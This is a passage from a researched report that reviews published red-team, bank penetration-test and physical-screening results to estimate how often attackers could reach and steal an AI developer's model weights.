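These totals are inferences, not CISA's own figures, and they could be too low if even the rarest methods succeeded more than once. By these totals, successes with valid accounts rose from 0.63 per assessment in 2021 to 0.94 in 2023, and successes with phishing links rose from 0.44 to 0.60. Both methods' shares of all successes fell because the testers recorded far more successes with all other methods, 106 in 2023 compared with 17 in 2021. Reading the percentages as success rates would wrongly suggest that valid accounts worked in 51.5 percent of assessments in 2021 and only 41 percent in 2023, perhaps because of better password security.

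CISA probably counts each method once per assessment, in which case 0.94 successes per assessment means that valid accounts worked in 94 percent of assessments. The 2023 percentages imply only 63 successes at running commands through the command line in 143 assessments, although testers type commands throughout most tests. They also imply only 77 successes at moving between machines with a copied hash, which one team may do many times in a week. If CISA instead records three deceived employees as three successes, the true share for valid accounts is lower than 94 percent.

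If CISA does count this way, the teams gained access in at least 135 of the 143 assessments in 2023, or of 145 if the infographic's total is right. The break-in rate for 2021 would be between 63 and 100 percent. The goal in each case is initial access, which falls far short of theft.

The 94 percent figure needs two further cautions. Successes with valid accounts rose from 6 in 37 assessments to 70 in 112 within a year, and a change in what CISA records is a more likely cause than password habits worsening that fast. CISA's initial-access column for 2023 also included password cracking, for which a team often needs hashes taken from inside the network.

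The other problem is that the 94 percent figure also covers the week of internal testing. CISA notes that testers can obtain valid accounts from inside or outside the network but does not separate the two, so some of the 135 successes may have come after the client had given the team a connection. The figure is best read as the chance of obtaining a working account within two weeks, with some help, rather than the chance of breaking in from the internet.

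The phishing figure is easier to interpret because a phishing email imitates an attack from outside. If CISA counts each method once per assessment, phishing links worked in 60 percent of the 2023 assessments. That rate is on the border between a 3 and a 4 on RAND's scale, close to the 4 that RAND's experts gave a lone professional for social engineering. If the published 26 percent were misread as a success rate, it would correspond to only a 2 and make the experts seem far too pessimistic.

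Even 60 percent could be too low for assessments that included phishing, since some clients may have excluded phishing from theirs, and email is only one form of social engineering. The figure could also be too high by RAND's definition of success, because CISA does not report how many phished accounts led to anything valuable.

Exfiltration, the removal of data from the network, is the step nearest to theft. The 2021 percentages imply 61 successful exfiltrations in 112 assessments, so the teams took data out in at most 54 percent of them. In some of the other assessments, the testers probably chose not to, since a team that has shown it can reach a file may see no need to remove it.

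CISA warns that the sample is too small to be a rigorous statistical representation of the sectors it covers. The warning applies especially to comparisons between years, because the number and mix of organisations changed.

### Two Coast Guard figures with a clear denominator

The written analysis for 2023 also contains two true rates, both from the Coast Guard's assessments. Its teams cracked password hashes to reach domain administrator accounts, the most powerful kind on the network, in 89 percent of their assessments, and they found default passwords at 94.4 percent of the organisations they assessed. The 89 percent figure is the closest CISA comes to publishing a break-in rate for a named goal.

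The sample may have been only 18 assessments, since 16 and 17 successes out of 18 would produce the two percentages. If so, the true rate behind the 89 percent figure could be as low as about 65 percent. The 89 percent figure also includes whatever the teams achieved during the internal week.

Nearly all of these organisations had default passwords in use, which helps to explain the Coast Guard's 89 percent figure. They were probably easier targets than the SL1 company that RAND assumed in its scores, so the figure probably overstates how often a similar team would take control at an AI developer.

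## What happens when a team must reach a protected asset unnoticed?

CISA's testers do not have to hide during their two-week assessments, which limits what those tests show about theft. CISA also runs months-long red-team exercises that only a few of the target's employees know about. These employees, whom CISA calls trusted agents, tell the team which systems matter most. The team tries to reach these "sensitive business systems" without alerting anyone else, much as a thief would have to do to copy model weights.

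Four advisories from February 2023 to August 2026 describe such exercises at five organisations. The teams got into all five from outside, though at one only for minutes. They reached the most sensitive systems less often. The defenders' responses ranged from nothing to isolating a machine within two minutes.

### One login prompt short of the target

In advisory AA23-059A, CISA (2023) describes a three-month exercise in 2022 at a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. CISA considered the operator's security mature. The goal was to get into two specialised servers.

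The team found nothing easy to exploit on the operator's more than three million in-scope internet addresses, so it turned to phishing. It emailed seven employees, built a rapport with some of them, and invited them to a virtual meeting. Two of the seven downloaded and ran the team's file, which gave the team a foothold at two sites. The team then sent a second round of emails to employees with administrator rights on one server, and this gave it a lasting foothold. That server was misconfigured, and the team used it to take over the domain controller, which checks logins across a Windows network.

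The team then took over the software that the operator used to manage its computers remotely. This gave it full control of three workstations whose users worked with the target servers, but it never reached the servers. The team had a plan for the first server that CISA called "seemingly viable", but ran out of time. At the second, one set of passwords failed for unknown reasons, and another led to a prompt for a multifactor passcode that the team did not have. The exercise ended before the team could try a workaround.

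The team saw no sign that anyone had noticed it. It then took 13 conspicuous actions to provoke the defenders. The defenders did not react to 10 of these, including the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network.

CISA's summary is slightly too harsh in stating that the operator failed to detect the team even during this noisy phase. According to the detailed results, defenders stopped one attempt to collect data and isolated the machine, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack.

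### Valuable servers without extra protection

Advisory AA24-193A (CISA, July 2024) describes a 2023 exercise at a large federal civilian agency, run under a programme called SILENTSHIELD. In these exercises, a team imitates a hostile state without warning, then helps the defenders improve. This one lasted about eight months, with the last three spent working with the defenders. The team aimed to take over the agency's Windows network and find routes into other networks.

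The team got in twice. The first time, it exploited a known flaw in an unpatched web server to reach a group of machines running Solaris. It gained full control of those machines but could not move on to the Windows network because it had no working passwords for it. The team promptly told its contacts about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch.

The team got in a second way through phishing, when an employee opened its file. On an open shared drive, the team then found a list of passwords left by a former employee. Two of the accounts had powerful administrator rights and passwords more than eight years old. The team used them to take over the whole Windows network and reach several of the agency's most critical servers. According to CISA, these servers had no noticeable protection beyond that of ordinary machines. The team also used the agency's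 links with partner organisations to get into a machine at one of them.

CISA's summary describes the team as undetected for the whole first phase, but this means only that nobody put the signs together and removed the team. Security software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first phishing file, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators investigated the odd traffic for weeks, but the staff of the agency's security operations centre (SOC), who monitor for attacks, did not know about it. The team watched the administrators at work and reinstalled its software elsewhere.

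A fault in one of the team's tools also sent 8 gigabytes over the network in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag the transfer. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take 125 afternoons. But the team wasn't trying to move data quickly, so 8 gigabytes an afternoon is not an upper limit on what it could have taken.

### Defenders who had a warning

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), advisory AA24-326A, covers an exercise of about three months at another infrastructure organisation, where the defenders resisted the intrusion. The team had to reach a series of sensitive systems, the last of which was the network of operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes.

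Phishing failed this time. The team wrote to 13 employees, and one of them ran two malicious files. The organisation's workstations ran two security products, and the team had learned of only one before the attack. The other stopped the files, though nobody read the alert it generated.

The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found a web shell, a small program for running commands on a web server remotely, left over from an earlier authorised test. The organisation's security staff had warned about the outdated software on that server, but management had accepted the risk. From that server, the team found keys to hundreds of Linux servers, and about two weeks after getting in it controlled the Windows network too. It then gained access to six sensitive systems through a server used to manage other servers.

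The team had immediately reported the web shell and the flaw because it thought them too dangerous to leave open, and this prompted the defenders to start hunting. A week later they declared an incident, and over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines. They also noticed that someone was using a stolen key at unusual times. CISA credits them with delaying the team's access to many sensitive systems.

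The team and the trusted agents eventually agreed that the defenders should stop blocking the team and only watch. The team's later actions show which routes existed, but not whether it could have used them against active resistance. A real intruder would not have had this agreement, but would not have warned the defenders either.

Even after the truce, the team never found a path to the operational technology network. It reached a database that received readings from the equipment and opened a monitoring screen, but found no way to control the equipment. It had also planted software on administrators' workstations, hoping someone would connect one of them to a more sensitive network. As far as the team could tell, this never worked.

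The team also tested data theft, again with a gigabyte of mock data. A proxy, which relays outgoing traffic, probably blocked the first attempt. The second succeeded because the team sent the data in blocks of 100 megabytes. Hours later, the defenders cut off the machine and the channel it had used. That would have been too late to protect model weights, because the team would already have had a copy. But a terabyte would take 10,000 such blocks, which would give the defenders far longer to notice.

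### The same attack on two organisations

In the newest case, CISA ran exercises simultaneously at a government services provider and a water and wastewater utility. It described them in advisory AA26-237A, published on 25 August 2026. The two defenders can be compared directly because the team used nearly identical methods against both, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

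At the government services organisation, the team used a web application's default passwords to send phishing emails from an internal address. It got onto four workstations and then took over the Windows network, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). The SOC received alerts but had too many false ones to handle. Its staff closed one genuine alert as a false alarm because nobody could work out who owned the affected server, according to IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*. IntelFusions also reports that the team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

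The utility's defenders caught each malicious file as it ran and isolated the affected machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The team could get no further from outside and had to switch to an assumed breach (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). The SOC also intercepted some of the team's later activity. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the team still eventually took over the Windows network and reached sensitive systems and cloud resources at both organisations.

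*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) treated the utility's result as a success, while *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) counted it as a complete defeat. Both news reports are defensible, because they describe different parts of the exercise. The utility stopped the team when it attacked from outside, but not once the team had access. The second result is more relevant to the threat from insiders and from attackers with a better way in, such as a zero-day.

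Neither organisation had restricted how accounts used by programs could log in to its cloud systems. CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use this control, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026). An AI developer that keeps weights in the cloud may well lack it too.

### Getting in, reaching the asset and staying unnoticed

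| Organisation | Entry from outside | Sensitive systems reached | Defenders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator (2022 test) | Phishing | Neither of the two targets | None until the team made noise |
| Federal agency (2023 test) | Unpatched server; phishing | Several critical servers | Scattered investigations that did not stop the team |
| Infrastructure organisation (published 2024) | Leftover web shell, after phishing failed | Some, but not the operational technology | Weeks of hunting after CISA's warning, then a truce |
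| Government services organisation (published 2026) | Default passwords, then phishing | Yes | Alerts, but no action |
| Water utility (published 2026) | Phishing, for 20 minutes at most | Yes, but only after an assumed breach | Isolated each machine within 20 minutes |

The team gained a lasting foothold from outside at four of the five organisations. At three, it reached at least one sensitive system without an assumed breach. It did so without an effective response from the defenders at only two of those three, the federal agency and the government services organisation. A yearly average of successful entries would not show these differences. The 2022 test of the infrastructure operator would count as a clear success for the team, although the team reached neither server it was after.

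Staying unnoticed did not guarantee success either. The operator's defenders missed almost everything the team did, but the target servers withstood the team's attacks for three months. In the 2024 advisory, the defenders found much of the team's activity, but the team still compromised several sensitive systems.

In a rough comparison across its exercises, CISA also says that gaining access to Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on a Windows network, is "not unusual" in most of them, while defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly are rare. This fits the Coast Guard's figure of 89 percent for reaching domain administrator accounts. An AI developer should therefore plan for an intruder who controls its office network, and judge its security by the defenses that remain between that network and the weights.

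### Which controls held

Extra protection around the asset made the clearest difference. The operator in the 2022 test kept its sensitive servers on separate networks, required multifactor authentication for some of those servers, and put firewalls on their administrators' workstations. The federal agency had nothing comparable around its critical servers, so the team could use them almost as soon as it controlled the Windows network. RAND's SL1 already includes multifactor authentication, but it only helps protect the weights if the machines that hold them require it.

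Network separation also kept the team away from the operational technology. An AI developer can only partly copy this, because a server that runs a model must both hold its weights and answer customers' requests. Separation fails if one management tool can reach both sides. In all three exercises from the 2023 and 2024 advisories, the team took over software that administrators use to control many machines at once, and in two of them this brought the team to sensitive systems or right next to them.

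Strong passwords slowed the teams down. At the operator, the team copied the password hashes of 610 service accounts (accounts that programs use) but could not crack any of them. It also failed to crack any of the 115 hashes it tried in the exercise from *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. At the federal agency, it quickly cracked the weak password of a privileged account. The team still took over the Windows networks of the first two organisations, because it found stored keys or exploited misconfigured servers instead.

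Only quick isolation by the defenders kept a team from gaining a lasting foothold from outside, and it required no unusual product. Crystal Morin, a security strategist at Sysdig quoted by IT Pro, attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity on its network looked like. Sysdig sells security software, so her view that tools made no difference runs against her employer's commercial interest.

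Most of these controls delayed the team but did not stop it. When the three-month test in 2022 ended, the team still had one plan and several untried workarounds. An OC4 operation has a year, so the operator's result is much weaker evidence about a state than about a criminal gang.

### What class of attacker the teams resemble

All the teams come closest to OC3 in their time and methods. They used commercial and open-source tools, often modified to get past security software, and no reported method of entry depended on a zero-day.

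SILENTSHIELD is the hardest to assign to an OC level, because CISA set out to imitate a state. The team used more than seven remote-control tools, some custom-made, and exploited a flaw in the web server about two weeks before attack code for it appeared in a popular open-source toolkit. That takes more skill than an OC2 team has. But the simulated attack lasted five months, less than half as long as an OC4 operation, and the team got in through a known flaw and a phishing email. It is best described as a strong OC3 team working in the style of OC4.

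### What five cases can establish

The cases show that a team with roughly OC3 resources can take over the Windows network of an organisation whose security CISA considers mature. At some organisations, such a team can also reach the most valuable systems without the defenders responding effectively. This kind of operation is therefore feasible against an ordinary large organisation.

Five exercises are too few to give a precise estimate of how often such an attempt would succeed. The teams reached a sensitive system at three of the five organisations. If those organisations were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, which overlaps all five of RAND's ratings. They are not a random sample, because most of them asked for the exercise and CISA chose which results to publish.

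The same problem limits conclusions about single methods. Phishing gave the team a lasting foothold at three of the five organisations, while RAND's experts put OC3's chance of success with social engineering above 80 percent. If the true chance were exactly 80 percent, a team would still succeed at three or fewer of five organisations about a quarter of the time.

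## What do tests of banks and private companies report?

European central banks have overseen exercises in which hired teams attack a bank's live systems without the defenders' knowledge. The Dutch central bank alone coordinated more than 40 in about five years, compared with the five covert exercises that CISA has published.

Banks are among the best-defended private targets, so tests of them are the closest published comparison for a well-funded AI company. Bank supervisors describe the weaknesses that teams exploited but don't report how often the teams got in. The success rates commonly cited come from companies that sell tests.

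### How a bank test works

The UK's programme, CBEST, reached its tenth year in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic*. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), drew on CBEST for its own programme, TIBER (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), which began in 2016. In 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks turned TIBER into a common framework, TIBER-EU.

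Participation in the EU was at first mostly voluntary. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since 17 January 2025, requires threat-led penetration tests. The largest banks must undergo one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Banks can follow TIBER-EU to meet this requirement, but only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, according to the ECB's guide for supervised banks (2025).

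*TIBER-DE* (Sinn, 2022), a presentation by a member of the German central bank's testing team, gives typical lengths for the four stages of a TIBER test.

1. **Preparation (4 to 6 weeks).** A small control team inside the bank agrees with the authorities which critical functions to test, and hires outside specialists.
2. **Threat intelligence (6 to 8 weeks).** One group of specialists studies the bank as a spy would. It collects, for example, current passwords from leaks and public code repositories, then writes attack scenarios based on the groups most likely to target that bank.
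3. **Covert attack (10 to 12 weeks).** A second group carries out three to five scenarios against live systems. It may also break into buildings.
4. **Closure (8 to 12 weeks).** The attackers and defenders write up the test, and the bank plans its repairs.

The whole process takes about 28 to 38 weeks. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (2019), in which DNB officials Hielkema and Kleijmeer describe the first Dutch tests, gives a consistent figure of six to nine months. They explain that different people do the spying and the attacking because attackers who wrote their own scenarios might favour methods they already knew. They also found that attackers and defenders learned a lot from replaying the whole attack together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* guidance calls this joint review purple teaming because it combines the red team (the attackers) and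 the blue team (the defenders).

Sinn estimates that the attack takes about 100 person-days of outside work, plus 25 for threat intelligence and 20 for closure and overhead. Over 10 to 12 weeks, 100 person-days is about two people working full time. An OC3 operation has ten people working for several months, which is at least six times as much labour. The scenarios often imitate states, but the attackers have modest resources by RAND's measure.

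If the attackers spend too long on a bank's outer defences, the control team can give them a position deeper inside the network, which Hielkema and Kleijmeer call a "leg up". This leaves time to test whether the defenders notice an intruder and whether the attackers can get data out. A result showing that attackers reached a bank's most critical systems therefore does not necessarily mean that they broke in from outside.

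### What supervisors publish

The Bank of England, the ECB and Germany's Bundesbank do not give a break-in rate in their published accounts of these tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) rules out a "pass or fail" result. The Bundesbank's *TIBER-DE* page calls a test successful if the participants performed it correctly, so a TIBER test could be "successful" even if the attackers made no progress.

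Confidentiality was part of the arrangement from the start. Some participants feared that bad results would lead to penalties, which would discourage banks from agreeing to a demanding test. DNB therefore kept its testing team separate from its supervisors, who received a summary and could read the details only at the bank's premises. Even that summary must be "highly sanitised", according to DNB's *TIBER-NL Test Summary* template. The arrangement probably improves the tests but leaves less public information about their results.

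The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) has the newest findings, from 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure. It counts 469 "successful tactics", about 36 per assessment. Each is a single step that worked, such as finding a password or moving to another machine. A team could record dozens and still fail to reach its goal, and the Bank of England doesn't report how many steps failed.

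Many of the weaknesses were ordinary. Teams exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, and passwords employees had left in spreadsheets or on shared drives. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Attackers often got in through targeted phishing or a compromised supplier. Some firms had not separated their development systems from the ones that ran the business, and some could not reliably detect data leaving the network. These last two weaknesses would be serious at an AI developer, because researchers need to work with the weights and a thief would need to move terabytes of data.

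The same firms had rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. They rated themselves highest in day-to-day operations, which include detecting and analysing threats, but the testers had exploited poorly tuned monitoring at some of them. A company's opinion of its own defences is therefore weak evidence of how well those defences would perform.

Sinn reports that testers tried the passwords "Corona21" and "Sommer21" on many accounts, which worked in several of the German tests. In some cases they got into internal systems because the bank did not ask for a second proof of identity, so even a bank can fall short of SL1 in places. Elsewhere, testers used phishing emails and phone calls to get past this check, which supports the high ratings that RAND's experts gave social engineering. Sinn also lists zero-days among the methods used, and warns that detecting an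 attack does not mean stopping it.

Steven Maijoor, a DNB director, said that testers in the more than 40 Dutch tests since 2018 mostly managed to get into crucial parts of the banks' systems, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. His remark is the closest thing to a success rate. If "mostly" means more than half, a team of this size had better than even odds of reaching something important at a bank. That is a stronger result than initial access, though some of the teams may have received help.

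The ECB's better-known cyber stress test of 109 banks examined how they would recover from an attack. Its scenario assumed that all preventive measures had already failed, according to Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*. Nobody tried to break in, so the test doesn't show how hard that would be.

### Where the 93 percent comes from

Positive Technologies, a security company that tests many large Russian firms, has published break-in rates for several years. Its most quoted rate, 93%, comes from tests of its own clients between mid-2020 and mid-2021, though the headline of *Cybercriminals Can Penetrate 93% of Local Company Networks* applies it to companies in general. According to MSSP Alert's *Hackers penetrate 93% of local company networks, cyber simulation finds*, the sample was 45 attack scenarios, all from clients who had agreed to the use of their results.

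The other editions report similar rates. The goal in each is to get from the internet into the client's internal network.

| Period of the tests | Sample | Internal network reached | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 92% | – |
| 2019 | 28 projects | 93% | 4 days |
| Mid-2020 to mid-2021 | 45 scenarios | 93% | 2 days |
| 2021–2022 | "Dozens" of Russian companies | 96% | 5 days 4 hours |
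| 2023 | 28 projects | 96% | 10 days |

These are a seller's claims about its own product. A high success rate makes the testers look skilled and gives other companies a reason to hire them. Positive Technologies' *Pentesting results for 2023* also recommends the company's own vulnerability-management software. Outsiders have no access to the underlying reports, and the results cover only clients that chose to buy a test.

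Positive Technologies also chose which projects to count. For 2019, it left out tests with significant constraints or only a few target machines, according to its *What is penetration testing*, and the 2023 edition has a similar rule. This makes the counted tests more like real attacks, since criminals don't work under such constraints, but it also removes the tests in which the team was most likely to fail. However, the 2019 figure excludes social engineering and Wi-Fi attacks, so the team got into 93 percent of the networks without two methods a real attacker could use.

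The published percentages for 2023 fit 27 external tests, of which 26 succeeded. If those 27 clients were a random sample of large companies, the true success rate would probably be at least 81 percent, which corresponds to RAND's highest rating. They weren't a random sample, but 26 of 27 is close to the 94 percent inferred from the same year's assessments by CISA, a government agency with no commercial interest in the results.

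Financial organisations made up 29 percent of the 2020–2021 sample, or about 13 of 45. If the team tested all 45 from outside, its 93 percent success rate means it failed to get into only three. Even if all three were financial organisations, it got into about 10 of the 13. These clients were therefore not much safer than the rest, though the sample may have included small lenders as well as major banks.

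### From the network to something worth stealing

The rate is lower when the goal is closer to theft. In 2023, the team could access important confidential information, including intellectual property and employees' correspondence, in 64 percent of projects. Some of those projects included an internal test, so the rate for external attacks alone may be lower.

The team took full control of the Windows network in every internal test, once in six and a half hours and otherwise in one to seven days. This agrees with CISA's experience and with Positive Technologies' results for 2018. Silicon UK reported that the company's internal tests that year also gave its testers control of systems for managing cash machines and for sending transfers through SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. A bank has good reason to protect its payment systems as carefully as an AI developer protects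 its weights.

About a quarter of the clients in 2023 named the events they most wanted to prevent, and the team confirmed that 90 percent of these events were possible. This may not be equivalent to the result of a red-team exercise with a stated goal, because in the 2020–2021 study the testers stopped one step before causing harm. If they did the same in 2023, they judged the last step possible without trying it. CISA's 2022 exercise at an infrastructure operator showed that the last step can be the hardest.

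Zero-days played a smaller part than weak passwords or outdated software. In 2019, Positive Technologies' testers used them to get into 14 percent of the companies. That is less than the 20 to 40 percent chance that RAND's experts gave a lone professional, but the testers, like CISA's, had little need for zero-days when they could guess a password. Positive Technologies also employs specialists in finding zero-days, so its teams are a poor model of a lone professional in this respect.

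In 21 percent of the 2023 projects, the company found traces of earlier intrusions, such as programs that an attacker had left on a server to run commands. This evidence does not depend on how skilled the testers were. The figure is a minimum, because a careful intruder would have left no trace.

### How long does a break-in take?

The average time to reach the internal network rose from four days in 2019 to ten in 2023, after a dip to two days. The Positive Technologies figure for 2021–2022 lies in between. In 2019, the longest successful attack took ten days. The increase may mean perimeters became harder to breach, but the clients also changed from year to year, and a few slow projects can raise the average of a small sample.

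All these times fit within the several weeks that RAND allows an OC2 attacker. They cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how long a determined team would have needed to break into the companies that kept the testers out. They also don't include the time a real attacker might spend moving slowly to avoid detection.

The testers' estimates of the skill required are less reliable than their recorded times. Positive Technologies judged that a low-skilled attacker could have entered 71 percent of the networks in 2019 and 63 percent in 2023, both slightly higher than RAND's rating for amateurs exploiting unpatched software. But no low-skilled attacker took part in these tests, and an expert who has just found a simple route may underestimate how hard it was to find. Surveys that ask testers how fast they can usually break in have a similar weakness, because the respondents are rating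 their own ability.

### Does repeated testing keep attackers out?

The one company that kept Positive Technologies out of its internal network in 2023 had been through several earlier tests and had worked thoroughly on the flaws they revealed. The team got only as far as the buffer zone between the internet and the internal network, but it still found a way to reach a database with the personal details of more than 460,000 users. A thief might likewise reach AI model weights on an internet-facing server without entering the developer's office network.

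A single success is weak evidence that repeated testing works, because Positive Technologies doesn't say how many of the 26 companies it broke into had also been tested before. Its overall break-in rate did not fall between 2018 and 2023.

The bank programmes should provide better evidence because they test the same institutions more than once. DNB planned a second test for every core Dutch institution between 2019 and 2021, so Maijoor's 40-plus tests probably include many repeats. The testers still mostly succeeded, but "mostly", like the Pentagon's summary judgements, is too vague to rule out a real improvement.

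The UK's 2024 CBEST report still found gaps in basic defences after ten years of testing, as the news service FIN noted, and the 2025 report calls some of the gaps it found foundational. Different firms take part each year, so these reports can't show whether any one firm improved. The Bank of England also strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments. A new team is more likely to find something the last one missed, but the change makes a firm's successive results harder to compare.

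There is firmer evidence that scrutiny makes banks spend more. In *Disciplining digital risk*, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues studied confidential data on the 109 banks in the ECB's stress test. They found that investment in cybersecurity rose by about 45 percent after the ECB announced the exercise, mainly at banks that had been spending less than expected. The spending data don't show whether those banks became harder to break into.

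The bank results are a reason for AI developers not to assume that money and regulation remove basic weaknesses. Model weights may be easier to protect than customer records, because a developer can keep them on relatively few machines and give few people access, while large banks have old systems, many suppliers and thousands of employees who need the records. But regulators have also organised tests of banks for years, and a developer without that experience may have more forgotten passwords and unpatched servers that it hasn't found.

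## How often do covert testers get past guards, screeners and locked doors?

An attacker who reaches a server in person may be able to copy model weights or plant a device without attacking the network from outside. RAND's experts gave every class of attacker below OC4 at most a 20 percent chance of getting past physical access controls. Some bank tests include breaking into buildings, but the most detailed counts of physical tests come from US government agencies.

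In published tests, defenders' results range from complete failure to almost complete success. Undercover investigators carried a knife blade into all 30 veterans' medical facilities they tested in 2025, while guards at nuclear sites performed ineffectively in only 3 of 106 mock attacks from 2023 to 2025. The tests involved very different tasks, and most do not measure how often an intruder gets into a place closed to the public.

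### Bomb parts and batons at federal buildings

The Federal Protective Service (FPS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects about 9,000 federal buildings. Contract guards work at about 2,500 of them, where they X-ray bags and send visitors through metal detectors.

In 2009, GAO investigators carried the components of a homemade bomb past the guards at all ten buildings they tested. The buildings were rated level IV on a five-level scale of risk, and their tenants included a senator, a representative and the Department of Homeland Security. Once inside, the investigators assembled the device and carried it around several floors in a briefcase.

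FPS responded by starting its own covert tests. By 2010, its guards had missed the prohibited item in 35 of 53 tests (66 percent).

GAO tested guards again in early 2024, running 27 tests at 14 buildings, 11 of them high-risk. In each test, an investigator tried to bring in a police baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife, carried in a backpack with everyday items such as clothing, an umbrella and a notepad. The guards missed the weapon in 13 of the 27 tests, or 48 percent, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025). GAO did not choose the buildings at random. It also tested most of them more than once, so a single badly run checkpoint could account for several misses.

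FPS's own tests gave a similar result. FPS recorded 529 tests in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, and GAO discarded 41 because the records were unclear or did not support the stated outcome. In the remaining 488, guards missed the item about half the time. The figure is more credible because FPS had reason to show its guards performing well, yet its results matched an outside auditor's.

The FPS records are less useful for explaining the failures. Staff recorded similar outcomes as a pass in one test and a fail in another, and usually gave the cause of a failure as "human factor". Some of the accompanying descriptions GAO read pointed to faulty equipment or a poor second search. In other recorded failures, the guard had found the item but had not notified officials.

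The miss rate appears to have fallen from 100 percent in 2009 to about 50 percent, but bomb components may be harder to recognise than a baton. FPS also changed its tests, cutting the number of scenarios in October 2012, restoring some in December 2014, and introducing a standard kit of test items in 2022. FPS pass rates for the early 2010s are not public, though GAO's *Homeland Security* (2015) describes them as low.

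Counts of the items guards find can't replace covert tests. FPS guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, but nobody knows how many got through. The counts also depend on what guards think they should report. In its 2015 report, GAO described a building with about 670 visitors a day that recorded some 23,000 items a year, and a larger one with 4,100 visitors a day that recorded about 200. Guards at the larger building had gone five years without reporting any because they thought only confiscated items counted.

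There is little sign that the guards have improved since 2024. Some guards who missed a simulated bomb had received unrelated training on how to search sensitive areas of the body. GAO recommended that FPS train guards on the specific tasks they failed and analyse its test results regularly. GAO reviewed FPS's updates in May 2026 and still considered both recommendations unfulfilled.

The investigators could enter these buildings as members of the public, and only the objects in their bags were forbidden. The 48 percent therefore measures how often they smuggled an object past a guard, and it is a poor guide to how often an intruder could enter a building that admits only employees.

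### Why did court officers do better?

The US Marshals Service, which protects federal courts, also uses contract guards and tests them itself. Its testers try to get around the screening point or bring in a prohibited item such as a weapon.

| Fiscal year | Tests of screening | Officers passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 335 | 83% |
| 2011 | – | 91% |
| 2012 | – | 92% |
| 2013 | 628 | 92% |

By these figures, testers succeeded about 57 times in 2010 and about 50 times in 2013, although the Marshals Service ran nearly twice as many tests in 2013.

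Around 2010, court officers were stopping more than four-fifths of the tests, while FPS guards found about a third of the items. Experience may explain part of the gap. Court officers are often former law enforcement officers, according to the Center for Public Integrity, while GAO found that some FPS guards had not completed their screening training. Self-testing cannot explain the gap, because both agencies tested their own contractors.

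The Marshals Service may also have set easier tests. GAO did not check whether the two agencies' tests were comparable, and it omitted the details of both from its public report. The court results combine attempts to bypass the checkpoint with attempts to smuggle an item through it, so there is no separate rate for unauthorised entry.

Missed tests may also have inflated the court pass rate. From 2010 to 2013, the Marshals Service ran 45 percent of the intrusion tests its policy required. In the four districts GAO visited, the share ranged from 2 to 63 percent. If districts with weak security also tested less often, the national pass rate would be too high. The figures are also more than a decade old, so they show that contract guards can reach a high pass rate but not that court officers still do.

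### What is official about the airport tests?

The best-known screening results come from airports, but they are also the least well documented. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, its internal watchdog, ran undercover tests at passenger checkpoints in 2015 and 2017. The public accounts describe weaknesses in equipment, procedures and screener performance, but the inspector general classified the detailed results.

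The failure rates people usually quote come from leaks. ABC News reported in 2015 that testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Its 2017 figure of about 80 percent is less reliable, because the source agreed only that the number was roughly right.

Neither figure came with the details needed to interpret it, such as how the testers hid the items or chose the airports. If the 2015 figure is accurate, airport screeners did worse than the guards at federal buildings, even though screening is their main job, but the inspector general's testers may have hidden things better. The leaks support the finding that screeners often miss hidden objects, but the counts from federal buildings are better evidence of how often they do.

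### Knives, vodka and staff-only rooms at veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs more than 1,300 medical facilities. For GAO's *Facility Security* (May 2026), investigators made unannounced visits to 30 of them, including urban and rural hospitals and clinics, and ran three kinds of test.

In the weapons test, an investigator walked in with a backpack containing a multi-tool whose blade was longer than the 2.5 inches the law allows in federal buildings. Nobody found it at any of the 30 sites. But 28 of the sites had no metal detector, and neither VA policy nor the federal security standard requires one. At one of the other two, the detector was not in use. At the last, it went off, but nobody questioned the investigator. The test therefore included only one working checkpoint. The result mainly shows that most of these hospitals do not screen visitors, which some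 managers defend as a way to keep the hospitals welcoming.

In the second test, an investigator sat in a waiting room for five minutes and drank from a bottle that appeared to contain vodka, which VA generally prohibits. Staff did not confront the investigator in 25 of 26 attempts. Security personnel were nearby in eight of the 26, and other employees were nearby in five more. The test did not involve theft, but it shows how rarely staff challenge a stranger who is openly breaking a rule.

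The third test is the most relevant to weight theft, because the investigators tried to enter areas closed to the public. GAO reports that they succeeded at eight of 16 sites, where they reached staff offices, storage areas, treatment rooms and a laboratory for drawing blood. Locked doors kept them out at five sites. At two, staff stopped and questioned them after they had gone in. If GAO does not count those two among the eight successes, the investigators got in at ten sites.

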